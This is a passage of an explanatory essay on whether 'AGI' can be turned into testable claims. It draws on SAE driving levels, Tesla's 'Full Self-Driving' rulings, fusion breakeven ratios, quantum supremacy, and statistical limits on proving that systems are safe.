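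Musk's lawsuit ended without the court having to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI or how to define the term. By the time the trial opened in April 2026, the dispute was mainly about whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity by turning OpenAI into a business. Musk wanted more than $100 billion in damages for OpenAI's nonprofit arm. On 18 May the nine jurors found unanimously that he had sued too late, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims.

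### The case for an imprecise goal

In March 2025, OpenAI wrote that it used to expect a sudden moment when AI went from toy problems to changing the world, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. The Decoder quotes this passage and finds it odd that, seven months later, the company signed a contract that depended on a declaration of AGI. The two are compatible, because a contract can set a threshold in a gradual process. People mature gradually, for example, so lawmakers have to choose a voting age.

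In February 2025, Nadella mocked the idea of a company awarding itself an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI that October can be seen as an attempt to avoid this, since OpenAI could no longer award itself the milestone.

An imprecise goal can also be useful inside a company. Brockman told Stratechery that when he arrived at Harvard and asked about AI research, his professors showed him language programs that relied on rules written by people. He had no definition of AGI, but he could see that this approach would not lead to it, because no one could write enough rules. He was drawn instead to Turing's suggestion of building a machine that learns.

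OpenAI made a similar decision in 2026, when it stopped offering video generation. Brockman told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the video models belonged to a different branch of research from the GPT series, and that the company didn't have enough computing power for both. He compared a research group to a set of arrows, which cancel out if they point in random directions but add up if they point the same way. A shared idea of AGI helped OpenAI choose a direction, though Brockman conceded that the choice was a bet and that the company might be missing something.

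This is a good defence of having AGI as a goal, since research often starts without an exact one. It doesn't justify announcing that the goal has been reached, because that claim can be checked only if the goal is defined precisely. "Mission concept" fairly describes the role AGI plays for OpenAI's staff, but it doesn't help a customer decide whether Astra can run her accounts department.

OpenAI prefers a numerical measure for rules that would bind other companies. On 30 November 2026 it published an essay proposing that developers show they have adequate safeguards before passing certain capability thresholds. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the company's most promising basis for these thresholds is perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ.

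Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the text has *N* words and the model gave the *i*-th word a probability of *pᵢ* before seeing it, then the perplexity is

(1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × ... × 1/*p*_N)^(1/*N*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely words. A better model that gives each correct word a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2.

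Two laboratories can compute a model's perplexity and get the same answer if they use the same text and divide it into words in the same way. They would have to keep the text secret, because a model that had memorised it would have a perplexity close to 1 without being any more intelligent. A model can predict text well without being able to do a job, which may be why OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

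## How other engineering fields turned vague targets into tests

OpenAI's proposal to regulate by perplexity replaces a vague word with a number that two laboratories can check. In other engineering fields, "self-driving", "breakeven" and "quantum supremacy" also began as loose descriptions of something people hoped to build. If those fields found tests that most people accept, perhaps AI researchers can find them too.

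### Requirements and specifications

Software engineers distinguish verification, checking that a system meets its specification, from validation, checking that the specification captures what people wanted. Barry Boehm, a software engineer, put the difference as two questions: are we building the product right, and are we building the right product? If the specification for a payroll program mistakenly lists last year's tax rates, a program that applies those rates correctly passes verification but fails validation.

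In their 1997 paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson explain how the two checks fit together. They separate the machine (the computer system engineers will build) from the environment, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* summarises as the part of the real world relevant to the project. They then distinguish three kinds of statement.

- R, the requirement, describes how people want the environment to be once the machine is running.
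- K, the domain knowledge, describes how the environment behaves whatever the machine does.
- S, the specification, describes how the machine should behave where it meets the environment.

The engineers' job is to show that

K, S ⊢ R,

which means that R follows logically from K and S together. Course slides by Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call this the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

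Jackson (1997) explains in *The meaning of requirements* that a specification (S) gives programmers enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. A programmer who works only from S therefore cannot notice a mistake in the domain knowledge (K), which describes that environment.

For example, reverse thrust helps a plane slow down after landing but would be disastrous in the air. Suppose the engineers write the following.

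- R: reverse thrust is available exactly when the plane is moving along the runway.
- K: the wheels are turning exactly when the plane is moving along the runway.
- S: the software makes reverse thrust available exactly when the wheels are turning.

If K and S are true, R must be true as well. Suppose the runway is so wet that the plane slides on a film of water and its wheels don't turn. The plane is moving along the runway, so the pilot should have reverse thrust. But the software withholds it because the wheels aren't turning, as S requires. The machine meets its specification, but the requirement fails because K was false, so nobody could have found the fault by testing the software against S.

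Something like this happened in Warsaw in September 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus landed on a wet runway. Its software held back some of the braking systems for about nine seconds because the sensors had not yet registered that the plane was fully on the ground. The plane ran off the end of the runway and two people died. The software's real conditions were more complicated than those in the example and also involved the weight on the landing gear.

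*Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (Araújo, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers recognise domain knowledge as important but still lack a systematic account of how to use it.

In this scheme, S for ARC-AGI-3 might be "the system learns unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do", and R might be "the system can take over an unfamiliar job". K would then have to be the assumption that anything that learns such games efficiently can also learn jobs. A perfect score can establish S, but inferring R also requires K, which Duhem would call an auxiliary assumption. ARC Prize was in effect doubting K when it declined to call Astra AGI despite its score.

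Engineers know how to look for false assumptions about the environment (K). The bigger difficulty with AGI is that people disagree about the requirement (R). Pilots, airlines and programmers all wanted reverse thrust on the runway and not in the air, whereas people who want AGI may want a scientist, a cheap workforce or a companion. Zave writes that for requirements, the environment "is the only thing". Many definitions of AGI, such as the ten cognitive domains of Hendrycks and colleagues, describe only the machine. 4gravitons' suggestion that AGI is whatever makes employers stop hiring people for intellectual work is much closer to a requirement, because it describes a change in the world.

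Engineers don't need a formal definition of every word, however. Zave and Jackson allow designations, informal descriptions of what the basic terms refer to. Someone has to explain "moving along the runway" in ordinary language, and the explanation works because pilots and programmers recognise the same cases. A specification of AGI could likewise use ordinary phrases such as "finished the accounts without help", as long as different judges would apply them the same way.

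### Levels of driving automation

SAE International, a professional body for engineers, first published its standard for driving automation, J3016, in 2014. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), avoids the term "self-driving". According to SAE, people use it for cars with no driver present, cars that no person is driving, and cars in which a system does any part of the driving. SAE also avoids "autonomous", a word that appears in OpenAI's charter, because some people reserve it for full automation and others apply it to every level.

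SAE instead defines six levels by who does which part of the driving.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when something goes wrong | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person who is ready to drive | Limited |
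| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The last column refers to the operational design domain, the conditions in which a feature is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or times of day. The level means little without the domain. Airport shuttles that run on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 car that can handle traffic on open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. SAE therefore describes a feature by both its level and its domain. One of its examples is a vehicle that drives itself only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Two people could easily agree on whether a given trip fits that description.

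The levels are a convention. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee, says in *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'*, an interview in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), that J3016 "could be other than it is" but is at least comprehensive and coherent. She adds that without it people could not have their current arguments about automation. Those arguments continue, and the International Organization for Standardization lists its own version, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as due for revision.

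J3016 is not a test, though. The committee states that J3016 imposes no requirements, and that no complete set of tests could verify a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what the feature is designed to do, so a Level 5 feature would not automatically drop to Level 4 because it encountered a road it couldn't handle. A level also doesn't indicate whether a car is safe, or how many miles it would have to drive to show that.

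So "this car is Level 4" is mainly a claim about how the work of driving is divided between the car and the person in it. One breakdown does not refute that claim, but if a feature sometimes relies on a person to take over in an emergency, it isn't Level 4.

Level 5 most resembles AGI and is the least exact level. A Level 5 car has to cope with all road conditions that a "typically skilled human driver" could reasonably manage. Anyone testing this would have to decide how skilled the typical driver is and what counts as reasonable. SAE allows a car to count as Level 5 even if it can't leave the United States, provided the reason is legal or commercial and not technical. The committee could be more precise about Level 4 partly because each manufacturer sets its own limits.

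SAE also rejects fractional levels, such as 2.5. The levels are categories, so a car that almost always handles an emergency alone is still at Level 3 if it sometimes needs a person. Brockman's estimate that AI is "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI would make no sense on such a scale.

### "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla kept using the word that SAE had rejected. From May 2021, it advertised driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and said the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". But the driver had to stay alert and ready to take over, which made it a Level 2 system.

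California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) brought a case against Tesla in November 2023. An administrative law judge heard it in July 2025 and concluded that both names were misleading. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in the state for 30 days. In *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department accepted the findings but said it would not enforce the manufacturing suspension. It gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for a month.

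Tesla complied and kept both licences, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

The department did not need an agreed definition of "self-driving" to reach this result. A Tesla is self-driving on the loosest of the three readings that SAE lists, which requires only that a system do some part of the driving. But "full" excludes that reading, and the car fails the stricter ones. The promise that the driver need take no action was even easier to check, because it contains no technical terms.

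Tesla sued in February 2026 to overturn the ruling, saying it baselessly portrays the company as a fraud, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026) quotes Tesla's argument that nobody could buy or use the features "without seeing clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous". This is a fair point about what a careful buyer would know. In making it, Tesla also concedes that the cars aren't autonomous, so the two sides now disagree mainly about whether the names misled people.

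European regulators also objected to the name. The Dutch authorities approved a restricted version of the system in April 2026 but said that a vehicle with it "is not self-driving", as Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports. In October, after Germany's transport ministry called the name misleading, Tesla began selling the system in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving" but kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States.

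*Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the new German web page as a translation of the American one with the product's name changed. It also reports that Tesla and the ministry agreed that the system may exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, whereas the Dutch version could reportedly exceed it by up to 50%. Anyone with a radar gun could test the 10% rule, whatever Tesla called the product.

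### Fusion breakeven

Fusion reactors release energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Researchers have long aimed for "breakeven", the point at which a reactor gives out as much energy as it takes in. This definition is incomplete, even though energy, unlike intelligence, has a standard unit. A reactor loses energy at every stage on the way to the fuel, so whether it reaches breakeven depends on where researchers measure the input.

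The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a US government laboratory in California, fires 192 laser beams into a metal cylinder about the size of a pencil eraser. The cylinder's walls give off X-rays, which crush and heat a capsule of hydrogen fuel inside. On 5 December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target, and fusion released 3.15 megajoules. To fire them, the facility drew about 300 megajoules of electricity. The two ratios are

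3.15 / 2.05 ≈ 1.54 and 3.15 / 300 ≈ 0.01.

The experiment therefore passed breakeven if you count the laser light as the input, but missed it by a factor of nearly 100 if you count the electricity. Physicists already had separate names for the ratios, so they didn't have to argue about which was the real breakeven. The names vary a little between research groups, but these are typical.

| Ratio | Fusion energy divided by | When NIF first exceeded 1 |
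|---|---|---|
| Fuel gain | Energy that reaches the fuel | 2013 |
| Capsule gain | X-ray energy that the capsule absorbs | August 2021 |
| Target gain | Laser energy that reaches the target | December 2022 |
| Wall-plug gain | Electricity that the lasers use | Not yet |

Before the 2022 experiment, NIF's researchers disagreed over what counted as "ignition". In an August 2021 experiment, the lasers delivered 1.92 megajoules and fusion released 1.37. This was ignition by one standard physical criterion, that the fuel heats itself faster than it loses heat. But it did not meet the definition that a National Academy of Sciences committee had set for NIF in 1997, which required fusion to release more energy than the lasers supplied. NIF met that definition in 2022.

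The ratios also show how much work remains. A power plant might turn about 40% of its heat into electricity. If its lasers turn a fraction *e* of their electricity into light, and its target gain is *G*, the plant makes as much electricity as its lasers use when

0.4 × *e* × *G* = 1.

NIF's lasers have an *e* of 2.05/300, or about 0.7%, so the target gain would have to be roughly 370. With 10% efficient lasers, a gain of 25 would be enough. In April 2025 NIF released 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a gain of about 4.1. The energy released was much higher than in 2022, but still under 3% of the electricity used. NIF mainly supports nuclear weapons research and its designers weren't trying to save electricity, so the low figure is not a failure by its own standards.

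Reactors that hold the fuel in place with magnets use another ratio, the fusion power divided by the heating power that enters the fuel. The JET reactor in England reached 0.67 in 1997. A year later Japan's JT-60U reported 1.25, but this was a calculation of what the ratio would have been if half the fuel had been tritium, a form of hydrogen that the reactor did not use. Commonwealth Fusion Systems said in 2025 that it aimed to exceed 1 in 2027. It has said which ratio it means, so we will be able to tell whether it succeeds.

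### Quantum supremacy

John Preskill, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, introduced the term "quantum supremacy" in 2012 for the point at which quantum computers can do something that ordinary computers can't, whether or not it is useful. But an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer if it has enough time and memory, so "can't" has to mean something like "can't in a reasonable time". Preskill did not say how long that was.

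In October 2019, Google claimed to have achieved quantum supremacy on one exactly specified task. Its Sycamore processor applied a random series of operations to 53 qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, and then produced a string of 53 zeros and ones. Quantum theory predicts that some strings are more likely than others. The task was to produce a million strings that reflected those probabilities. Google scored the result with the formula

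F = 2ⁿ × (average P) − 1,

where *n* is the number of qubits and P is the probability that theory assigns to each string the machine produced. For example, two qubits can produce four strings. Suppose their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. A machine that guesses at random produces strings with an average P of 0.25, so it scores 4 × 0.25 − 1 = 0. A perfect machine produces the likelier strings more often, which raises the average to

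0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365

and the score to 0.46. With many qubits, a perfect machine scores about 1. Sycamore scored only about 0.002 on the hardest version, but with enough strings even that is clearly better than guessing.

Sycamore took 200 seconds. Google estimated that Summit, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, would need 10,000 years. IBM, which had built Summit, replied with its own estimate of two and a half days, though it didn't run the simulation. A complete description of 53 qubits contains 2⁵³ numbers, which take up about 72 petabytes at eight bytes each. That is far more than Summit's working memory could hold, so Google had assumed a slower method. IBM pointed out that Summit could also use its hard disks.

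Two and a half days is still about 1,000 times as long as 200 seconds. As with the NIF experiment, whether the result counted depended on the definition. Google's claim held up against IBM's objection if supremacy means being much faster, but was in doubt if it means doing what an ordinary computer can't.

Later simulations on ordinary computers made that distinction unnecessary. In 2021 Feng Pan, Keyang Chen and Pan Zhang used 512 graphics processors to do Google's chosen task in about 15 hours, with a better score than Sycamore's. In 2024 another group in China used 1,432 graphics processors and reported finishing about seven times faster than Sycamore.

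Google's claim implied that no ordinary computer could do the task in anything like 200 seconds, so one fast simulation was enough to refute it for the computers of 2024. Google made the refutation possible by publishing the details of the task, which meant nobody could say the critics had simulated the wrong thing. It had also written in 2019 that it expected simulations to improve but better quantum processors to stay ahead.

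Google has since made stronger claims. In December 2024 it said that a newer chip, Willow, had taken under five minutes to complete a task of the same kind, which would take a leading supercomputer 10²⁵ years. That comparison again depends on the best simulation method known. In October 2025 Google reported a different calculation that took Willow 2.1 hours and would take the supercomputer Frontier about 3.2 years, or 13,000 times as long. This calculation produces a number that another quantum computer could check, unlike the earlier tasks, which produce a different random string on every run.

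Rivals still challenge such claims. In March 2025 D-Wave claimed supremacy in simulating magnetic materials, and two research groups soon reproduced part of the work on ordinary computers. That November, IBM and several partners set up a public website to track claims and attempts to beat them. Most researchers now prefer the term "quantum advantage", partly because "supremacy" reminded people of white supremacy. They also distinguish being faster at any task from being faster at a useful one.

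### Whether AGI could be treated the same way

Each field had something that AGI lacks. Fusion researchers could measure energy, a physical quantity whose definition they all accepted, as with temperature after Kelvin. Carmakers could limit a system to certain roads and weather. Quantum researchers could choose a single task and publish it. AGI has no agreed unit, and the word "general" seems to rule out choosing a single task or a narrow setting. When SAE removed the limits on roads and weather for Level 5, it too had to define the target by what a typical person could reasonably do.

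These fields also did less to define their original words than it may seem. SAE stopped using "self-driving", physicists split "breakeven" into several ratios, and quantum researchers tied their claims to particular tasks. These examples show that researchers can make progress without finding the one correct definition of a vague word, but not that they can find one.

AI researchers could therefore split "AGI" in the same way. They have already begun, with DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which borrows the idea of levels from driving, and with separate tests of learning, memory and long tasks. They could also copy SAE by stating a level together with a domain. A company might claim that its system can keep the books of a shop with fewer than 50 employees for a year, with an accountant checking only the entries the system flags. Two auditors could agree on whether it had done so. Employers and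 regulators would learn most of what they want to know from a few hundred claims like this, without anyone having to decide whether the system was AGI.

One objection to splitting "AGI" into parts, as fusion researchers did with "breakeven", is that they agree on how the parts of breakeven fit together. The ratios matter because a power plant has to sell electricity, and the formula for laser efficiency and target gain shows how they combine. There is no such formula for memory, learning and bookkeeping, so Hendrycks and colleagues had to choose the weights themselves. This is a good reason to doubt that separate results would ever add up to a verdict on AGI, but a weaker reason not to split the term, because most decisions don't need that verdict. Even OpenAI and Microsoft were able to replace it with dates.

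A more serious objection is that a general system should be able to do jobs nobody thought to list. A system could pass several hundred specified tests and fail at the next thing a customer asked for. Secret tests, such as ARC Prize's private games, help, but they can only sample the kinds of problem their designers have imagined. Carmakers have the same difficulty with unusual events on the road, and below Level 5 they reduce it by restricting where the car may go. A developer could restrict an AI system in a similar way, but the system would then lose some of the generality that many people wanted from AGI.

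Splitting a term also doesn't keep it out of advertisements. Tesla was still selling "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States more than five years after SAE's 2021 edition advised against "self-driving". Regulators got the name changed in Europe by focusing on whether the driver still has to pay attention. They could similarly require a company selling a product as AGI to state which parts of the work a person still has to check.

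## What it takes to falsify a claim that a system is safe

A regulator who knows which parts of the work a person still has to check will also want to know whether the product is safe. "Safe" is as loose a word as "self-driving", and safety is also hard to establish because harm that hasn't happened yet may still happen. Computer security researchers have long thought about this problem.

### Why security advice accumulates

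One break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, since an attacker may succeed tomorrow. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that nobody can therefore refute the claim that a particular precaution is necessary for security, because that would require observing a system that is secure without it.

The advice that a password must have more than six characters implies that every password that will never let an attacker in has more than six characters. To refute it, someone would have to find a password of six or fewer characters that will never let an attacker in. Herley has used a six-character password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but he can't offer it as a counterexample because someone may guess it next year.

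By contrast, the claim that long passwords are *sufficient* for security implies that every long password is secure, so a single attacker who guesses one refutes it.

Herley considers several ways around the problem. One is to define security as meeting a list of design goals, such as withstanding a certain number of password guesses. We can check whether a system meets the goals, and a break-in at a system that meets them all shows that they weren't enough, but we can't show that any of them was unnecessary. Another is to call a system insecure if an attack *can* succeed, whether or not anyone attempts it, but nobody can observe that something can't happen. Mathematicians do prove that some systems are secure, but only from assumptions about attackers. A successful attack may disprove the assumption that an attacker can't solve a certain problem, but no observation would show that it was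 too pessimistic to assume that an attacker can get hold of the file of stored passwords.

A weaker claim, such as "changing passwords regularly improves security", can be hard to falsify even though it looks easier to test. If we compared people who regularly change their passwords with people who don't and found equal rates of break-ins, a defender of the advice could still give several reasons for keeping it.

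- The measure may be a backup. Passengers on a ship with lifeboats fare no better than passengers on a ship without them unless the ship sinks.
- Attackers may be using an easier route for the moment.
- The attack may be too rare for the comparison to detect. If it hits one user in a million each year and the measure halves the risk, a study with a million people in each group would expect one victim in one group and half a victim in the other.

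Any of these could be true. Herley proposes that the defender state beforehand the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. If those conditions hold and the difference doesn't appear, the claim is false.

Without such conditions, security advice accumulates, because a new attack, or even an imagined one, is a reason to add a precaution, but no experience counts as a reason to remove one. Someone with 100 accounts who follows the advice to use a different random password for each would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, even if each password were only 40 bits long. That is like learning the first 1,362 digits of π. People also can't easily decide which advice to ignore. Herley cites a survey in which 231 security experts differed greatly about which measures matter most.

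Herley adds that unfalsifiable advice may still be good advice. His result also depends on setting no time limit. His own account would refute the claim that "every six-character password will let an attacker in within ten years". Organisations also sometimes drop a precaution without proving it unnecessary. In 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology advised against making people change their passwords on a schedule. People who have to keep changing a password tend to make small, predictable changes, a tendency researchers can test.

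### Harm of a stated type in stated conditions

The claim that a system is safe has a different form from the claim that a precaution is necessary. Suppose a company sells a robot that carries goods around a warehouse and says the robot is safe. If this means that no harm of type H occurs in conditions C, it is a general statement like "all swans are white", and one injury of type H in those conditions would falsify it. But no number of days without an injury can confirm it, because an injury could still happen the next day.

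Herley would agree, since he accepts that one successful attack refutes a claim that a measure is sufficient. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) treats this as how security research should advance, with each counterexample leading to a better claim, much as Lakatos thought theorems improve.

The company can make its claim unfalsifiable by leaving H undefined. If the robot bruises a worker's shin, the company can say that a bruise isn't the kind of harm it meant. If the robot then breaks someone's toe, the company can say that "safe" meant that nobody would die.

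Leaving C open has the same effect. If the robot runs over someone's foot, the company can say that she was standing in the wrong place or that the floor was wet. A promise that the robot is safe "when used correctly" may be the worst of all. If every use that leads to an injury counts as incorrect, the promise can no more be shown false than "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow". Herley makes a similar objection to warnings about "a sufficiently motivated attacker", because people can always say that past attackers weren't motivated enough.

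The company could instead promise that the robot will cause no injury that needs medical treatment, as long as it stays in the marked aisles, on a dry floor, at no more than one metre per second. Carmakers limit their claims in this way when they state an operational design domain. With these limits, the company's promise no longer covers the loading bay, where the robot may spend half its day. A company could even choose conditions so narrow that the robot hardly ever works in them, and its claim would then be falsifiable but of little use.

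Someone also has to look for the harm. When a medical trial reports no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Similarly, if a warehouse doesn't record injuries, its records can't refute a claim that its robots are safe.

Most engineers claim that harm is rare, not that it will never occur. They might claim, for example, that a system causes at most one death per billion hours of use. One death doesn't strictly contradict this, but it can make the claim very hard to believe. If the death occurs in the first 1,000 hours, either the claim is false or a one-in-a-million event has happened. If it occurs during the first 500 million hours, there is little reason to give up the claim, because even if it is true, the probability of at least one death in that time is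 about 39%.

### The rule of three

A clean record gives some support to a claim that failures are rare, and we can calculate how much. Suppose a system goes through *n* independent trials and has the same unknown probability *p* of failing each one. The probability that it passes them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. We want the value of *p* at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

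Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If *p* were higher than 3/*n*, we would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on *p*, and the shortcut the rule of three. In Mayo's terms, the claim that *p* is below 3/*n* has therefore passed a fairly severe test.

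For example, if 300 patients take a drug and none has a stroke, the upper bound on the stroke rate is 3/300, or 1% (the exact figure is 0.99%). If one of the 300 does have a stroke, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators expect companies to use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. It also warns that, paradoxically, the rule can make a side effect nobody has observed look more common than it is. This happens when people treat the bound as an estimate. A trial of 300 people with no strokes can't rule out a stroke rate of 1%, but that is no reason to expect 1% of patients to have one.

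### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators want each critical system of an airliner to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is less extreme than it sounds. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, there is still about a 10% chance that a given critical system will fail catastrophically in at least one of them, and each aircraft has many such systems.

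By the rule of three, testers would need

3 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion

failure-free hours to show that a system meets this requirement. A year has 8,766 hours, so one unit would have to run for about 340,000 years. A thousand units running day and night would take 340 years, or about 540 if one of them failed along the way.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA, also in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculate that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a single failure with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. The calculation assumes that the software is equally likely to fail on every input and that the tests match real operating conditions. They add that testing would take even longer if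 the probability of failure changed over time.

When testers fix each fault they find, the remaining faults take longer and longer to find, so extrapolating from the improvement does not make testing short enough to be practical. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program failed on 98% of inputs after one fix and on fewer than 0.1% after six. But even if the six programs in that experiment had kept improving at the same pace, finding the last fault that had to be fixed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that often cause failures tend to show up first, while those that rarely do stay hidden. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

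Another idea is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the three versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Testers would then only need to show that each version fails on no more than one input in a million, which is feasible.

However, programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independent programs would have. The experiment worked because the programs were fairly unreliable, and nobody could run it with better ones. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, any pair would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually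 failed together once in ten million hours, testers could watch for 100 years and probably see no joint failure. So although an experiment can show that the versions aren't independent, it can't show that they are independent enough.

Littlewood and Strigini also ask how confident someone should be about the future after a clean record. Suppose she starts with no idea how reliable the system is, and it then runs for *t*₀ hours without failing. By their calculation, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

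*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure and a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. An assessor could be more confident if she already had good reason to think the system was reliable, but most of her confidence would then come from that reason, not the test. The developer's track record also provides limited evidence. If its last eight systems all met the requirement and we know nothing else, a similar formula gives the ninth a 90% chance of meeting it. Even this figure assumes that someone could verify that the first eight did.

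Extremely reliable systems can still exist. American telephone switches reportedly kept to their limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers learned this from years of use, and people usually want to know whether a system is safe before they rely on it.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after about 20 years and thought its main point still held. Faster computers had made it practical to simulate very long tests, but trusting the results requires trusting the testing software, including the part that decides whether an answer is correct. They also complained that people had attributed to them a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system, since the program that shuts down a nuclear reactor can be a few lines long, while air traffic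 control runs on an enormous network.

### How many miles a driverless car needs

Cars kill people much more often than one critical aircraft system fails, so the numbers for driverless cars are smaller. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report of 2016, start from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse than this, a company would need about

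3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million

miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

This is a best case because it assumes that there are no deaths, that every mile carries the same independent risk, and that we know the human death rate exactly. If driverless cars sometimes kill people but are 20% safer than human drivers, a company would need about 11 billion miles to have a good chance of showing it, which would take the same fleet around 500 years. Injuries are easier to study because reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Driving 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

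Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015. Waymo, which took over the project, announced in 2025 that its cars had driven over 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel. So a company can now realistically collect 275 million miles, but mainly by carrying passengers after regulators have already allowed the cars on the road.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) is disappointed that RAND's report mentions neither of the 1993 papers. He quotes Phil Koopman, who considers the report dated because researchers have since explored the limits of such calculations in much more detail.

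### When future use differs from the tests

The rule of three also requires the trials to resemble future use. Suppose a driverless car completes 10,000 trips without a failure, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000. Only ten of those trips were in snow, where the car fails once in 50 trips, so it had an 82% chance of completing all ten without a failure. If the company then moves to a city where half the trips are in snow, the car will fail on 1% of its trips. That is over 30 times the bound, which was calculated correctly but for a different mix of trips.

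Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test software in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Engineers can test a steel bridge under a heavier load than it will ever carry in use, because a bridge that holds a 40-tonne lorry will also hold a 30-tonne one. But software can handle the inputs 30 and 40 correctly and still crash on 35.

An adversary makes the problem worse, because he chooses his inputs. Imagine a login page that mistakenly lets in anyone who types a particular 20-character string, because of a programming error. Testers who tried three million random strings would almost certainly find nothing wrong. They could correctly conclude that a random string gets in less than once in a million attempts. But an attacker who reads the code and finds the string will get in every time.

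If a company hires ten skilled people to attack its system and they fail for a month, that result is useful. But the rule of three doesn't apply to it, because the next attacker isn't a random draw from the same group and may know something the first ten didn't. Attackers may also change their methods in response to a defence. Herley still thinks probability has some use here, because real attackers have limited knowledge and money, and changing methods takes resources.

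### What engineers do instead

Engineers can't wait 340,000 years, so they rely on several kinds of evidence besides a clean record.

Engineers can design a system so that it is easier to check. Littlewood and Strigini recommend keeping it simple, changing as little as possible from designs that have worked well, and separating the parts that matter for safety from the rest. Engineers can also prove mathematically that a program has certain properties. But such a proof applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, so it wouldn't have helped with the reverse thrust on the wet runway, where the assumption about the wheels was false.

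Fault analysis breaks an unlikely accident down into events that are common enough to test. Suppose the warehouse robot has a scanner that stops it when someone is in the way, and a bumper that cuts the power if it touches anyone. It can injure someone only if both fail. If each fails at most once in 1,000 encounters, and they fail independently, both will fail at most once in a million. Testing the whole robot to that level would take three million encounters without an injury, while testing the scanner and bumper separately would take 3,000 each without a failure. The separate tests are enough only if the failures are independent, so the calculation would be invalid if a flat battery could disable both.

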